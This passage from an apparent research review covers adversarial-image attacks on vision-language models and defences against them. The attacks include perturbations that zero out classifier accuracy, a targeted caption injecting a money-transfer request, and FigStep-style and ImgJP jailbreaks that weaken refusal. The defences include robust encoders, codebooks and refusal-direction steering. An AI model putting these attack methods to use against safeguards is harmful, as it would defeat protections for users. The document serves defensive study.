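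The attacker can also affect all 576 image positions at once. Because patches share information in the encoder, a change in one corner of the image can alter the vector for an object elsewhere. In Chameleon, the end-of-image token may be another weak point.

The language model has only these vectors, so it can't check them against the pixels, and ordinary training doesn't teach it to recognise vectors from an altered image. Bhagwatkar and colleagues altered a photograph of fruit within a limit of 4/255, using only the tokeniser, to make its vectors resemble those of a different picture. The language model described a Samoyed dog, which was presumably a correct description of the vectors it received.

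Malik and colleagues likewise conclude that attacks work mainly through the vision encoder, even when the attacker takes the language model into account. Their evidence is that randomly transforming the image before encoding restored much of the accuracy of unprotected models. But they tested this only against attackers who didn't know about the transformations. Athalye and colleagues broke randomised defences by accounting for the randomness, so these transformations may offer little protection against an attacker who knows about them.

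### Whether a codebook protects

Quantising with a codebook erases most small shifts but magnifies any that cross a boundary between codes, as in the earlier two-number example.

When an image has many tokens, some are likely to be near a boundary. Suppose a slight change has a 1% chance of flipping any given code, independently of the others. An image with 128 codes then has a 72% chance of at least one flip, and an image with 1,024 codes is almost certain to have one. An attacker does better than this by choosing which changes to make. But one flipped code may be harmless, so it also matters whether the answer changes.

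Bhagwatkar and colleagues were the first to study this systematically. They tested UniTok, which has eight codebooks of 4,096 entries, and TiTok, which turns a 256-by-256-pixel image into 128 codes from a codebook of 8,192. For classification, they attacked the whole classifier with AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. For question answering, they combined three end-to-end attacks. They used the straight-through estimator so that the quantiser didn't block their gradients.

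| UniTok without protection | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification: ImageNet | 67.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Classification: Caltech101 | 85.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Classification: Imagenette | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Questions: VQAv2 | 73.2% | 14.4% | 8.5% |
| Questions: OK-VQA | 59.6% | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| Questions: GQA | 68.0% | 13.4% | 10.0% |
| Questions: average | 66.9% | 10.0% | 6.4% |

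Imagenette contains only ten easily distinguished classes, so guessing at random would get about 10% right. A score of zero means that every test image could be changed to produce a wrong answer. The higher scores on VQAv2 and GQA don't necessarily show more resistance, because many of their questions have only a few plausible answers and some wrong answers are harder to produce than others.

TiTok did no better. In FuseLIP, which uses TiTok's codes to match images with text, average accuracy over two classification and two retrieval tasks fell from 77.3% to 4.0% at 2/255. So neither tokeniser's codebook gives much protection on its own.

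Targeted attacks also worked, at least in the examples Bhagwatkar and colleagues show. With access to the whole model, they made UniTok's language model caption an ordinary street photograph with a request to transfer money. They don't give a success rate for these attacks.

### Why the number of changed tokens says little

Counting how many codes an attack changes is an obvious way to measure the damage to a discrete model. Bhagwatkar and colleagues did this for TiTok on 500 ImageNet images, using attacks that targeted only the tokeniser, and separated the attacks that changed FuseLIP's answer from those that didn't.

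| FuseLIP version and budget | Codes changed when the attack succeeded | Codes changed when it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Small, 2/255 | 124.5 of 128 | 76.8 of 128 |
| Small, 4/255 | 127.4 of 128 | 125.4 of 128 |
| Large, 2/255 | 122.8 of 128 | 118.3 of 128 |
| Large, 4/255 | 127.0 of 128 | 126.0 of 128 |

At 4/255, even failed attacks changed nearly every code. The model still answered correctly, probably because many of the new codes had similar meanings to the old ones. The number of changed codes partly distinguished successful attacks from failed ones in the small model at 2/255, but it can't replace testing the answer.

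It's more informative to also record how far the encoder's vectors moved, and then check the answer. If no code changes, the language model receives exactly the same input, so the answer can change only through randomness in how the model picks words. Codes can change without changing the answer, though.

Rebuilding an image from its codes isn't a reliable check either. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues attacked UniTok's vectors, the rebuilt image took on features of the target picture. But when they targeted the class label instead, the classifier gave the wrong label even though the rebuilt image still looked like the original.

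### Robust CLIP encoders

The usual defence is adversarial training, in which developers generate harmful image changes during training and teach the model to withstand them. Doing this for a whole vision-language model takes a lot of compute, so developers began with CLIP. Many models share its image encoder, and a more robust encoder can replace the original without changing the language model.

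An early method, TeCoA, trains the encoder to match altered ImageNet pictures with the names of their classes. According to *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025), it generalises poorly to other classification tasks and harms vision-language models that use the encoder. FARE, which Schlarmann and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs no labels. It trains the new encoder $g$ to give an altered image the same vector that the original encoder $g_{\text{orig}}$ gives the clean one:

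$$\min_{g}\; \sum_{x}\; \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon} \big\lVert g(x+\delta) - g_{\text{orig}}(x)\big\rVert^2 .$$

The inner maximum is a search for the most harmful change the trainer can find, and the outer minimum is the training that reduces the loss under that change. Because the target is the original vector, the language model keeps receiving roughly the input it learned to use.

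Liu, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *AdPO*, improve on FARE by adding a language model to the training. The model describes each clean picture and an altered copy, and training teaches it to prefer the first description. A second loss trains it to give that description for the altered copy too. To save computation, they use a language model with 450 million parameters and then move the trained encoder to LLaVA-1.5-7B.

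On VQAv2, LLaVA-1.5 with the original CLIP encoder scored 74.5% on clean images and 2.9% under attack at 2/255. With FARE, it scored 71.7% and 34.9%, and with AdPO, 73.6% and 52.3%. In targeted tests at 4/255, attackers got the exact text they wanted in all 100 attempts on the original model, three on the FARE version and none on the AdPO version. Zero successes in 100 attempts is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%.

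Keeping the new encoder close to CLIP makes it easy to swap in, but Malik and colleagues argue that it also limits how robust the encoder can become. They instead trained LLaVA around encoders that had already been adversarially trained on huge collections of web images and captions. Under strong attacks, accuracy on visual questions was 11.7 points higher on average than with FARE-type encoders. However, this approach requires retraining the vision-language model.

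Adversarial training of the whole model also made an ordinary CLIP-based LLaVA worse on both clean and altered images. When the model started with a robust encoder, the same training raised its robust accuracy on questions by a further 4.3 points. Developers therefore apparently need a robust encoder before they can usefully train the rest of the model.

Other recent work also adapts CLIP. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) and *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) bring text back into the training. The second does this by pairing web images with their own captions instead of class names. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains several robust encoders together and keeps their vectors aligned.

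Progress at larger perturbation budgets looks slower. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) reports that LLaVA with ordinary CLIP almost completely fails at 8/255. The paper's method beats FARE by only 1.4 points on visual questions at that budget. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* includes tests at 1/255, an eighth of that budget, so headline figures from different papers often aren't comparable.

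### Training only the tokeniser's encoder

Bhagwatkar and colleagues apply FARE's idea to discrete tokens. With $h_i(x)$ for the vector at position $i$ before quantisation, they train the encoder on

$$\min_{h}\; \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\; \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\; \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big\lVert h_i(x+\delta)-h_i^{\text{orig}}(x)\big\rVert^2 ,$$

where $D$ is the set of training images. The codebook, the language model and everything else stay frozen. Training takes one pass through ImageNet and uses no labels.

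Quantisation ought to help the defence because, unlike a continuous encoder, it tolerates some differences between the new vector and the old one. Both get the same code as long as they are on the same side of every boundary.

They trained four versions of UniTok, each with a different budget during training, and tested them end to end:

| Training budget | Questions, clean | Questions, 2/255 | Questions, 4/255 | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 2/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 |
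|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 10.0% | 6.4% | 67.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 4/255 | 62.5% | 45.2% | 35.2% | 66.9% | 31.9% | 10.5% |
| 8/255 | 59.1% | 47.1% | 39.4% | 58.3% | 40.3% | 23.6% |
| 12/255 | 57.5% | 47.0% | 40.0% | 50.4% | 36.5% | 25.6% |
| 16/255 | 54.6% | 45.6% | 38.6% | 42.3% | 32.1% | 23.6% |

The "Questions" columns average VQAv2, OK-VQA and GQA. The language model was never trained on altered images, yet its accuracy at 2/255 rose from 10.0% to 47.1% with the 8/255 version. This supports the view that most of the damage occurs before the language model.

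The defence also worked in the example captions that Bhagwatkar and colleagues show, where the protected model still described the fruit and the street scene. They don't report how often this happens.

### What the protection costs

The 8/255 version loses 7.8 points on clean questions. It loses about 10 points each on VQAv2 and OK-VQA but only 2.6 on GQA. The version trained with a 16/255 budget is worse than the 12/255 version on clean images and at both test budgets.

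Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. If only average accuracy matters, the 8/255 version beats the original once more than about 17% of images are adversarial at 2/255:

$$\frac{66.9-59.1}{(66.9-59.1)+(47.1-10.0)} \approx 0.17.$$

For the 4/255 version, the break-even point is about 11%. Most ordinary uses probably involve far fewer attacks than that. But a single successful attack can do much more harm than an ordinary mistake, so a developer may accept the loss even if attacks are rare.

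Training only the encoder is also faster. For the small TiTok model, one training step took 1.17 seconds per image, compared with 2.56 seconds for adversarial training of the full system. That system has only 68 million parameters, 25.8 million of them in the encoder. The speedup should be larger with a language model of seven billion parameters, although Bhagwatkar and colleagues didn't measure it.

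Training the whole system for one task gave better results on that task, but the resulting tokeniser transferred poorly to other tasks. On Imagenette, a fully trained TiTok classifier scored 79.4% under perturbations of 2/255, compared with 64.4% for the encoder-only method. On FuseLIP's retrieval tasks, the fully trained tokeniser scored only 15.2% and 31.8% on clean images, while the encoder-only one scored around 60% on both.

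The exact size of that gap is uncertain because the published comparison appears to mix results from the small and large versions of TiTok. Several of its figures match those the appendix gives for different models. TiTok's apparent benefit from training on a larger and more varied set of images is doubtful for the same reason. Among models of the same size in the appendix, those trained on the larger set have slightly lower averages.

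The protection is also far from complete. Even the best version loses about 12 points at 2/255, a change of less than 1% in each pixel value. Bhagwatkar and colleagues report that the codes of the protected TiTok models hardly change under attack, but they counted code changes only for attacks on the tokeniser alone. End-to-end attacks changed many of these models' answers, which they could do only by changing the codes.

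### Q-MLLM, a codebook as the defence

Zhao, Li and colleagues take the opposite view of quantisation in *Q-MLLM*, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. They argue that continuous image vectors make vision-language models easy to attack, and they add codebooks to a LLaVA-style model as a defence.

Zhao and colleagues' model has two codebooks. The first has 16,000 entries and replaces each of the 576 projected patch vectors with the nearest entry. The second has 128 entries and quantises CLIP's summary vector for the whole image. They used a small set of labelled images to identify which of these 128 codes occur mostly with harmful content, such as pornography or weapons. If a new image gets one of those codes, the system refuses immediately, before the language model processes the image.

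They first trained the projector and the codebooks with the encoder and language model frozen, then trained the language model alone. They mainly measured the defence success rate, which is the share of harmful inputs that don't lead to a response GPT-4o judges harmful. ImgJP is an attack that alters pixels to make the model comply with harmful requests. FigStep writes the request into the picture as text, and MM-SafetyBench uses generated pictures of harmful subjects.

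| Model | ImgJP, unlimited budget | FigStep | MM-SafetyBench | Average over six attack settings | Harmful pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 26.2% | 43.0% | 64.8% | 49.5% | 1.0% |
| Q-MLLM-7B | 100% | 96.6% | 96.5% | 98.4% | 75.9% |
| InstructBLIP | 33.2% | 43.2% | 66.4% | 51.9% | 0.6% |
| InstructBLIP with codebooks | 100% | 90.2% | 87.8% | 95.9% | 62.8% |

The drawbacks in ordinary use seem moderate. Q-MLLM-7B wrongly rejected 3.6% of harmless images. It averaged 78.9 on POPE and scored 27.9 on MM-Vet, compared with 83.3 and 29.2 for LLaVA-1.5. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, it scored five points higher than LLaVA-1.5. Quantisation is unlikely to have caused that gain, and the two models use different language models (Llama 2 and Vicuna).

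The main doubt concerns the perfect scores against ImgJP. Zhao and colleagues assume an attacker with full access to the model, but they credit the result to the quantiser blocking the attacker's gradients, a kind of protection that Athalye and colleagues repeatedly broke. An attacker with full access can pass gradients through the quantiser the way training does, and Bhagwatkar and colleagues did this when they reduced UniTok's accuracy to zero. Zhao and colleagues varied the attack's step size and found that its progress levelled off early, but they report no test that passes gradients through the quantiser. They also say they can't guarantee robustness against gradient-free attacks.

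The 100% score with an unlimited budget resembles one of the warning signs, but it isn't conclusive here. With no limit on the change, some picture will always make a classifier give the wrong label, but there may be no picture that makes a model comply with a particular harmful request. Pictures do weaken this model's refusals, though. It refused every FigStep and MM-SafetyBench request in text alone, but only 96.6% and 96.5%, respectively, when the pictures were included. The ImgJP result may therefore mean that a harmful picture exists but the search failed to find it.

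The improvement on FigStep and MM-SafetyBench is harder to dismiss, because these attacks don't use gradients. The coarser patch vectors may make writing and other details harder to read, or the check on the whole image may catch some of the pictures. Zhao and colleagues don't test the two codebooks separately against these attacks, so it's unclear how much each contributes.

### Continuous and discrete inputs compared

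It's tempting to settle the matter by comparing published scores. These are for VQAv2:

| Model | Training budget | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, original CLIP | None | 74.5% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, FARE | 2/255 | 71.7% | 34.9% | 23.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, AdPO | 2/255 | 73.6% | 52.3% | 37.6% |
| UniTok model, original | None | 73.2% | 14.4% | 8.5% |
| UniTok model, protected | 4/255 | 67.4% | 50.5% | 44.4% |
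| UniTok model, protected | 8/255 | 62.7% | 52.4% | 46.6% |

The clearest result is that both kinds of model fail badly without protection. The unprotected discrete model does a little better, but the two groups differ in their encoders, training data, test images and attacks, and the protected versions also had different training budgets. Liu, Gui and colleagues used 500 randomly chosen images, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about four points.

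The InstructBLIP models in *Q-MLLM* are the closest to a matched pair because they share an architecture and differ mainly in the codebooks. But the comparison measures refusals rather than correct answers, includes the separate check for harmful images, and has the same problem with gradients.

No published comparison seems to isolate the effect of quantisation on robustness. Such a comparison would require training the same encoder and language model on the same data, with and without a quantiser, and attacking both end to end using methods that account for the quantiser. Bhagwatkar and colleagues leave the effects of codebook size and quantiser type to future research, so it's also unknown whether a tokeniser that rounds its vectors, such as ARM's, would be more robust than UniTok.

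## Measuring how images weaken refusal, and correcting it

Some models refuse a harmful request in text but answer it when an ordinary picture comes with it, so an attacker doesn't always need an adversarial image. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, tested this on 1,110 harmful requests from the VLSafe dataset. Each request comes with a harmless photograph but makes sense without it. The table gives the share of answers that another language model judged unsafe.

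| Input | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | ShareGPT4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request and photograph | 61.5% | 31.8% | 57.1% |
| Request and blank image | 56.9% | 38.5% | 52.4% |
| Request and a caption of the photograph | 5.5% | 1.3% | 5.3% |
| Request alone | 1.9% | 0.7% | 4.1% |

Images probably weaken refusal because the language model learned to refuse from text alone. An image adds hundreds of vectors unlike any in that training, and these likely move the activations away from the region where the model learned to refuse. The content of the picture can't be the main cause, because a blank image has nearly the same effect as a photograph. Training on images hasn't erased the ability to refuse either, because the same model still refuses nearly all the requests when they are given as text alone.

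### The refusal direction

To measure this movement, an analyst first needs the refusal direction. The usual method takes harmful text requests that the model refuses ($U$) and harmless ones that it answers ($S$), records the residual stream at the last position of each prompt, and subtracts one average from the other:

$$r^l = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{t\in U} x^l(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t\in S} x^l(t), \qquad \hat r^l = \frac{r^l}{\lVert r^l\rVert}.$$

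The next step is to run the model on one request twice, once with the image and once with a text version of it, usually a caption. With $x_{\text{img}}$ and $x_{\text{txt}}$ for the two activations in the same layer, the image's shift is $m = x_{\text{img}} - x_{\text{txt}}$, and its component along the refusal direction is $m\cdot\hat r$. A negative value means that the image moved the activation away from refusal. Removing only that component gives

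$$x' = x_{\text{img}} - (m\cdot\hat r)\,\hat r .$$

Suppose an activation has two numbers and the unit direction (1, 0) points towards "unsafe". The text version of a request is at (2, 1), and the image moves it to (0.5, 2). The shift is (−1.5, 1), of which (−1.5, 0) lies along the unsafe direction. Subtracting that part from (0.5, 2) gives (2, 2), which restores the first number to its text value without undoing the image's change to the second. If the model refuses whenever the first number exceeds 1.5, it refuses the text version, answers the version with the image, and refuses again after the correction.

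In general, $x'\cdot\hat r = x_{\text{txt}}\cdot\hat r$, so the corrected activation has the same position along the refusal direction as the text version's activation. If the caption leaves out what makes the request harmful, the correction can't restore that information.

### Removing the whole shift

Liu, Shang and colleagues had earlier tried a blunter correction. They estimate the image's effect by running the request with a meaningless image and without any image, then add the difference back:

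$$x' = x_{\text{img}} + \alpha\,(x_{\text{query}} - x_{\text{blank}}).$$

(A later equation in the paper has the opposite sign, which would make the shift larger.) If a blank image moves the example request from (2, 1) to (0.8, 1.3), the correction with $\alpha = 1$ gives (1.7, 1.7). This restores most of the first number but also removes part of the second, which may hold useful visual information.

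Applying a separate correction to each request lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate of unsafe answers on VLSafe from 61.5% to 3.2%. A single correction for the whole dataset lowered it to 5.4%. The model lost little performance on the two ordinary tests, with its ScienceQA score falling from 68.0% to 66.1% with separate corrections.

### ShiftDC

Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) introduced the more selective correction, called ShiftDC, in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*. Their direction points towards "safe", which doesn't change the result. They also compute it from harmful and harmless text requests without checking which ones the model refuses, so it may partly measure harmfulness instead of refusal.

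They first looked for the shift in LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B, another early open model. A simple classifier trained on the middle layers' activations could tell harmful text requests from harmless ones about 90% of the time. When requests included images, the same classifier labelled about 70% of the harmful ones and about 95% of the harmless ones "safe". The average shift had a cosine similarity with the direction towards "safe" of above 0.7 for harmful requests that the models answered and below 0.2 for those they refused.

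A classifier trained on requests with images was right only about 65% of the time. This rules out the simplest explanation, that every image moves the activation by the same vector, because that would leave harmful and harmless requests as far apart as they are in text. Either the shift varies a lot between requests, or the models only partly detect the harm that a picture shows.

Zou and colleagues then tested ShiftDC on five models. MM-SafetyBench has 13 scenarios and puts the harmful part of each request into a generated picture, an image of text, or both. The table gives the share of requests that LLaVA-1.5-7B answered. The last two columns are averages over the eight scenarios, such as fraud and malware, that the paper reports separately.

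| Input | All 13 scenarios, no defence | All 13, ShiftDC | Eight scenarios, no defence | Eight, ShiftDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 49.2% | – | 22.5% | – |
| Generated picture | 45.4% | 38.0% | 17.7% | 7.9% |
| Picture of writing | 69.3% | 39.7% | 52.7% | 9.6% |
| Both | 70.5% | 43.6% | 53.3% | 10.3% |

ShiftDC looks much better on the eight listed scenarios than on the full set. In the other five scenarios, the averages imply that LLaVA answers about 92% of requests even in plain text, which leaves little refusal to restore. The scoring also counts any response without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, even a harmless one.

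Generated pictures without writing didn't weaken refusal here, although the paper says they slightly increased attack success. The attack success rate fell in three of the five models and rose by at most 2.6 points in the other two. Requests written inside pictures caused most of the increase in attack success. On FigStep, which uses only such pictures, ShiftDC cut LLaVA's attack success rate from 62.4% to 8.5%.

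The correction barely affected ordinary use. LLaVA's score on MM-Vet went from 30.5 to 30.4, and Qwen-VL's from 40.9 to 39.7. On harmless datasets, the share of requests the models classified as unsafe rose by at most 1.6 points. An older defence, ECSO, replaces the image with a caption when the model's first answer looks unsafe. It did almost as well on FigStep (9.7%), but it lowered LLaVA's MM-Vet score to 25.4. ShiftDC's main advantage is therefore that the model can still use the image. ShiftDC needs two extra passes through the model, one to write the caption and one to process it.

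Zou and colleagues also explain why warning prompts make models refuse too much. A prompt telling the model to check the image carefully moved both harmful and harmless requests towards "unsafe".

### Whether the refusal mechanism still works

A model could fail to refuse because its refusal mechanism doesn't work when an image is present, or because nothing triggers the mechanism. In *MMALIGNER*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue for the second explanation. They used 972 harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench, each in a text version and a version with an image.

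To find out how far an activation must move before the model refuses, they took 20 harmless requests and pushed each one along the refusal direction until the answer became a refusal. The median distance, $\tau$, is their refusal boundary. They estimated it separately for text and for images. An input is inside the boundary if

$$\delta(x) = (x-\mu)\cdot\hat r - \tau > 0,$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation for harmless requests of the same kind.

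| Model | Refused, text | Refused, with image | Inside boundary, text | Inside boundary, with image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 41.6% | 0.6% | 31.9% | 0.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 30.4% | 4.0% | 31.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82.0% | 49.8% | 91.6% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 76.2% | 49.3% | 89.0% | 51.9% |

The share of inputs inside the boundary follows the refusal rate fairly closely. Two closed models also refused less often with images. GPT-5.4-mini's refusal rate fell from 83.0% to 57.0%, and Gemini-3-Flash's fell from 69.0% to 46.9%.

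The most useful experiment shifted the activations for 50 harmless requests with images by the boundary distance. The models refused 68–92% of the requests when the shift was along the refusal direction, 0–8% when it was in the opposite direction, and 0–18% when it was at right angles. The effect therefore depends on the direction of the shift and can't be explained by damage from moving the activations.

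This shows that the final step, from activation to refusal, still works with images, but not that the model recognises the harm in the picture. ShiftDC's 65% classifier result suggests that recognition may be part of the problem, in which case "present but not activated" describes only part of the mechanism.

Zhang and colleagues tried in two ways to rule out that the models had failed to recognize what was being asked. Two language models judged 97–99% of the pairs to have the same intent, but according to the printed instructions, these judges saw only the text part of the request with the image. That text often just asks for steps to carry out the activity named in the picture, so in those cases the judges couldn't have known what the activity was. The second check is more convincing. When the tested models didn't refuse, 83–98% of their answers at least partly addressed the harmful request,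 which they could hardly do without understanding it.

The size of the drop is less certain than it appears in the table, where LLaVA refused 0.6% of the 972 requests with images, or about six. Elsewhere, the paper reports that undefended LLaVA refused 25.4% of a 772-request subset, or about 196. The paper can't have counted refusals the same way for both figures.

### Training activations across the boundary

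MMAligner's own remedy changes the model's weights, using 200 of the paired requests. For harmful requests with images, it minimises

$$L = 0.5\,\log\!\big(1+e^{-\delta(x)}\big) + 0.05\,\max\big(0,\delta(x)\big)^2 .$$

The first term pushes the activation inside the boundary, and the second keeps it from moving much further, since that could make the answers incoherent. Their sum is lowest at $\delta \approx 1.2$, slightly inside the boundary. Other terms keep the activations for harmless requests where they are.

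After training, the four models refused 99–100% of the test requests from MM-SafetyBench, while their MMBench scores fell by about 1% on average. The improvement extended to SaLAD, a set of risky everyday situations that training didn't include, where the average refusal rate rose from 24% to 75%.

Zhang and colleagues report that their method beats ShiftDC by a wide margin, but they tested a simplified version that moves every input by the same amount along one direction. The original computes a separate shift from each image's caption, so the reported drop of 21–32% on MMBench for this group of defences is weak evidence of how the original performs.

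### Steering away from adversarial images

ShiftDC starts from a text version of the request, which isn't much help when the harmful effect comes from pixel changes that no caption would mention. Wang, Wang and Zhang (2024), in *Steering Away from Harm*, built a defence called ASTRA for such images. It gets its direction from adversarial images instead of text:

1. Create 16 adversarial images that make the model comply with harmful requests.
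2. For each one, hide random sets of visual tokens 96 times and record how likely the model is to begin its answer with "Sure".
3. Fit a simple linear model to find the 15 tokens that raise this probability most.
4. Subtract the activation with those tokens hidden from the activation with all of them present, then average over the images.

The result, $v$, points towards harmful answers. As the model writes, ASTRA changes the activation $h$ at each new token to

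$$h' = h - \alpha\,\max\!\big(\cos(h-h_0,\,v)\,\lVert h\rVert,\;0\big)\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert},$$

where $h_0$ is an average activation over many ordinary inputs and $\alpha$ sets the strength. If $v$ is (1, 0), $h_0$ is (1, 1) and $\alpha$ is 0.5, an activation at (2, 1) moves to about (0.88, 1). One at (0.5, 1.5) stays where it is, because relative to the average it points away from harm. Without subtracting $h_0$, the method would change both.

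On Qwen2-VL-7B, adversarial images with a perturbation budget of 16/255 succeeded in 67.3% of attempts without the defence and 6.1% with it. For MiniGPT-4-13B, the rate fell from 44.6% to 9.1%. Qwen2-VL's MM-Vet score fell from 49.1 to 48.7, and generating each token took 2% longer.

Those results assume that the attacker doesn't know about ASTRA. When the attacker had the weights, the direction and the steering strength, new images with the same budget succeeded against the defended Qwen2-VL in 58.2% of attempts. The success rate was lower on the defended MiniGPT-4, at 13.6%, and the defence partly protected LLaVA-1.5-13B, reducing the rate from 51.8% to 30.0%. Most of the protection disappeared on Qwen2-VL, although Wang and colleagues describe it as robust in most cases.

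MMAligner also tests an attacker with full knowledge who alters images within a budget of 8/255. At most 5% of attempts on any model produced a coherent harmful answer. However, the attack used only ten search steps, and every reported rate is a multiple of 5%, which suggests about 20 attempts per model. A longer search on more images could easily find more failures.

### Separate subspaces for images and text

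Steering with a refusal vector computed from text gave weaker protection against adversarial images. When Wang and colleagues steered Qwen2-VL this way, attacks at 16/255 still succeeded 29.1% of the time. A vector computed from text jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, didn't help at all. This counts against the idea that one direction captures every way of getting past refusal.

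Fu, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models*, therefore compute separate sets of directions for visual and text tokens. Their method, CARE, works on the feed-forward blocks in a few middle layers. For each kind of token, it solves

$$C_m u = \lambda\, C_b u,$$

where $C_m$ and $C_b$ are the covariance matrices of activations for malicious and benign inputs. The solutions $u$ with the largest $\lambda$ are directions in which malicious inputs vary much more than benign ones. CARE removes these directions from the activation, adds back part of a benign activation, and then combines the visual and text corrections.

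These directions differ from the earlier refusal directions because CARE subtracts each group's own average before it computes the covariances, which removes the difference between the averages. If malicious and benign inputs had different averages but the same covariance, the difference of means would separate them, but CARE would find no direction that does.

It still works well in practice. The table shows how often attacks on Qwen2.5-VL-7B succeeded. JailBreakV is a benchmark of jailbreak prompts paired with images.

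| Directions removed | JailBreakV | MM-SafetyBench | Adversarial images, 64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 36.3% | 73.2% |
| Text only | 10.7% | 26.7% | 30.2% |
| Visual only | 14.3% | 17.5% | 27.5% |
| Both | 6.6% | 8.7% | 10.7% |
| Random | 22.3% | 36.1% | 73.1% |

Both sets of directions contribute on all three tests, while random directions have no effect. MM-Vet scores fell more than with ShiftDC or ASTRA, by 5.7% for Qwen2.5-VL. The results for LLaVA-OneVision follow the same pattern, but the paper gives two different rates for it on JailBreakV without a defense, 45.7% and 22.0%.

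### How far the account holds

The shift occurs in models with different designs. Llama 3.2 Vision takes in the image through cross-attention, and its refusal rate still falls by 27 points. But nobody in these studies transfers a direction from one model to another. Each model needs its own direction and layer, and Zhang and colleagues chose layers 23, 29, 24 and 30 for their four models.

Different images also cause different shifts. Blank images weaken refusal on VLSafe, while generated pictures barely weaken it on MM-SafetyBench. An average shift can therefore be a poor predictor of a particular image's effect.

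The caption is also a doubtful baseline. On a second dataset from Liu, Shang and colleagues, made up of jailbreak prompts, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 12.7% of the prompts alone but only 4.9% with a caption added. A harmless caption can evidently change refusal by itself. In ShiftDC, the model writes the caption after reading the request, so it may also describe the danger more openly than the user did. This could be why the corrected LLaVA answered fewer requests than it did in plain text (9.6% compared with 22.5% in the eight listed scenarios).

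Besides the caption baseline, I'd want to see the shift measured against the request alone and the request with a blank image. If all three baselines give a similar component along the refusal direction, the result probably doesn't depend on the caption's wording.

These corrections work well, but that doesn't prove that the shift causes the failures, because pushing any activation far enough towards refusal makes a model refuse, whatever the reason it answered before. ShiftDC provides stronger evidence because it makes the model refuse harmful requests while barely affecting its responses to harmless ones.

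None of these experiments measured the shift in a native multimodal model. A direction computed from text may work differently in Chameleon and Emu3, because their image and text activations stay far apart and much of the visual information passes through the end-of-image token. Images have made a model with discrete visual tokens comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, though a defence trained on text representations remained largely effective. Knowing whether the cause is the same would require measuring the shift in such a model.

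Steering defences also have practical limits. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can switch off a correction applied during text generation. MMAligner builds its correction into the weights, but training on 1,000 harmless examples lowered its average refusal rate from almost 100% to 83%. Attackers who can't modify the model can still reword their input, which research from September 2026 found weakens steering defences.
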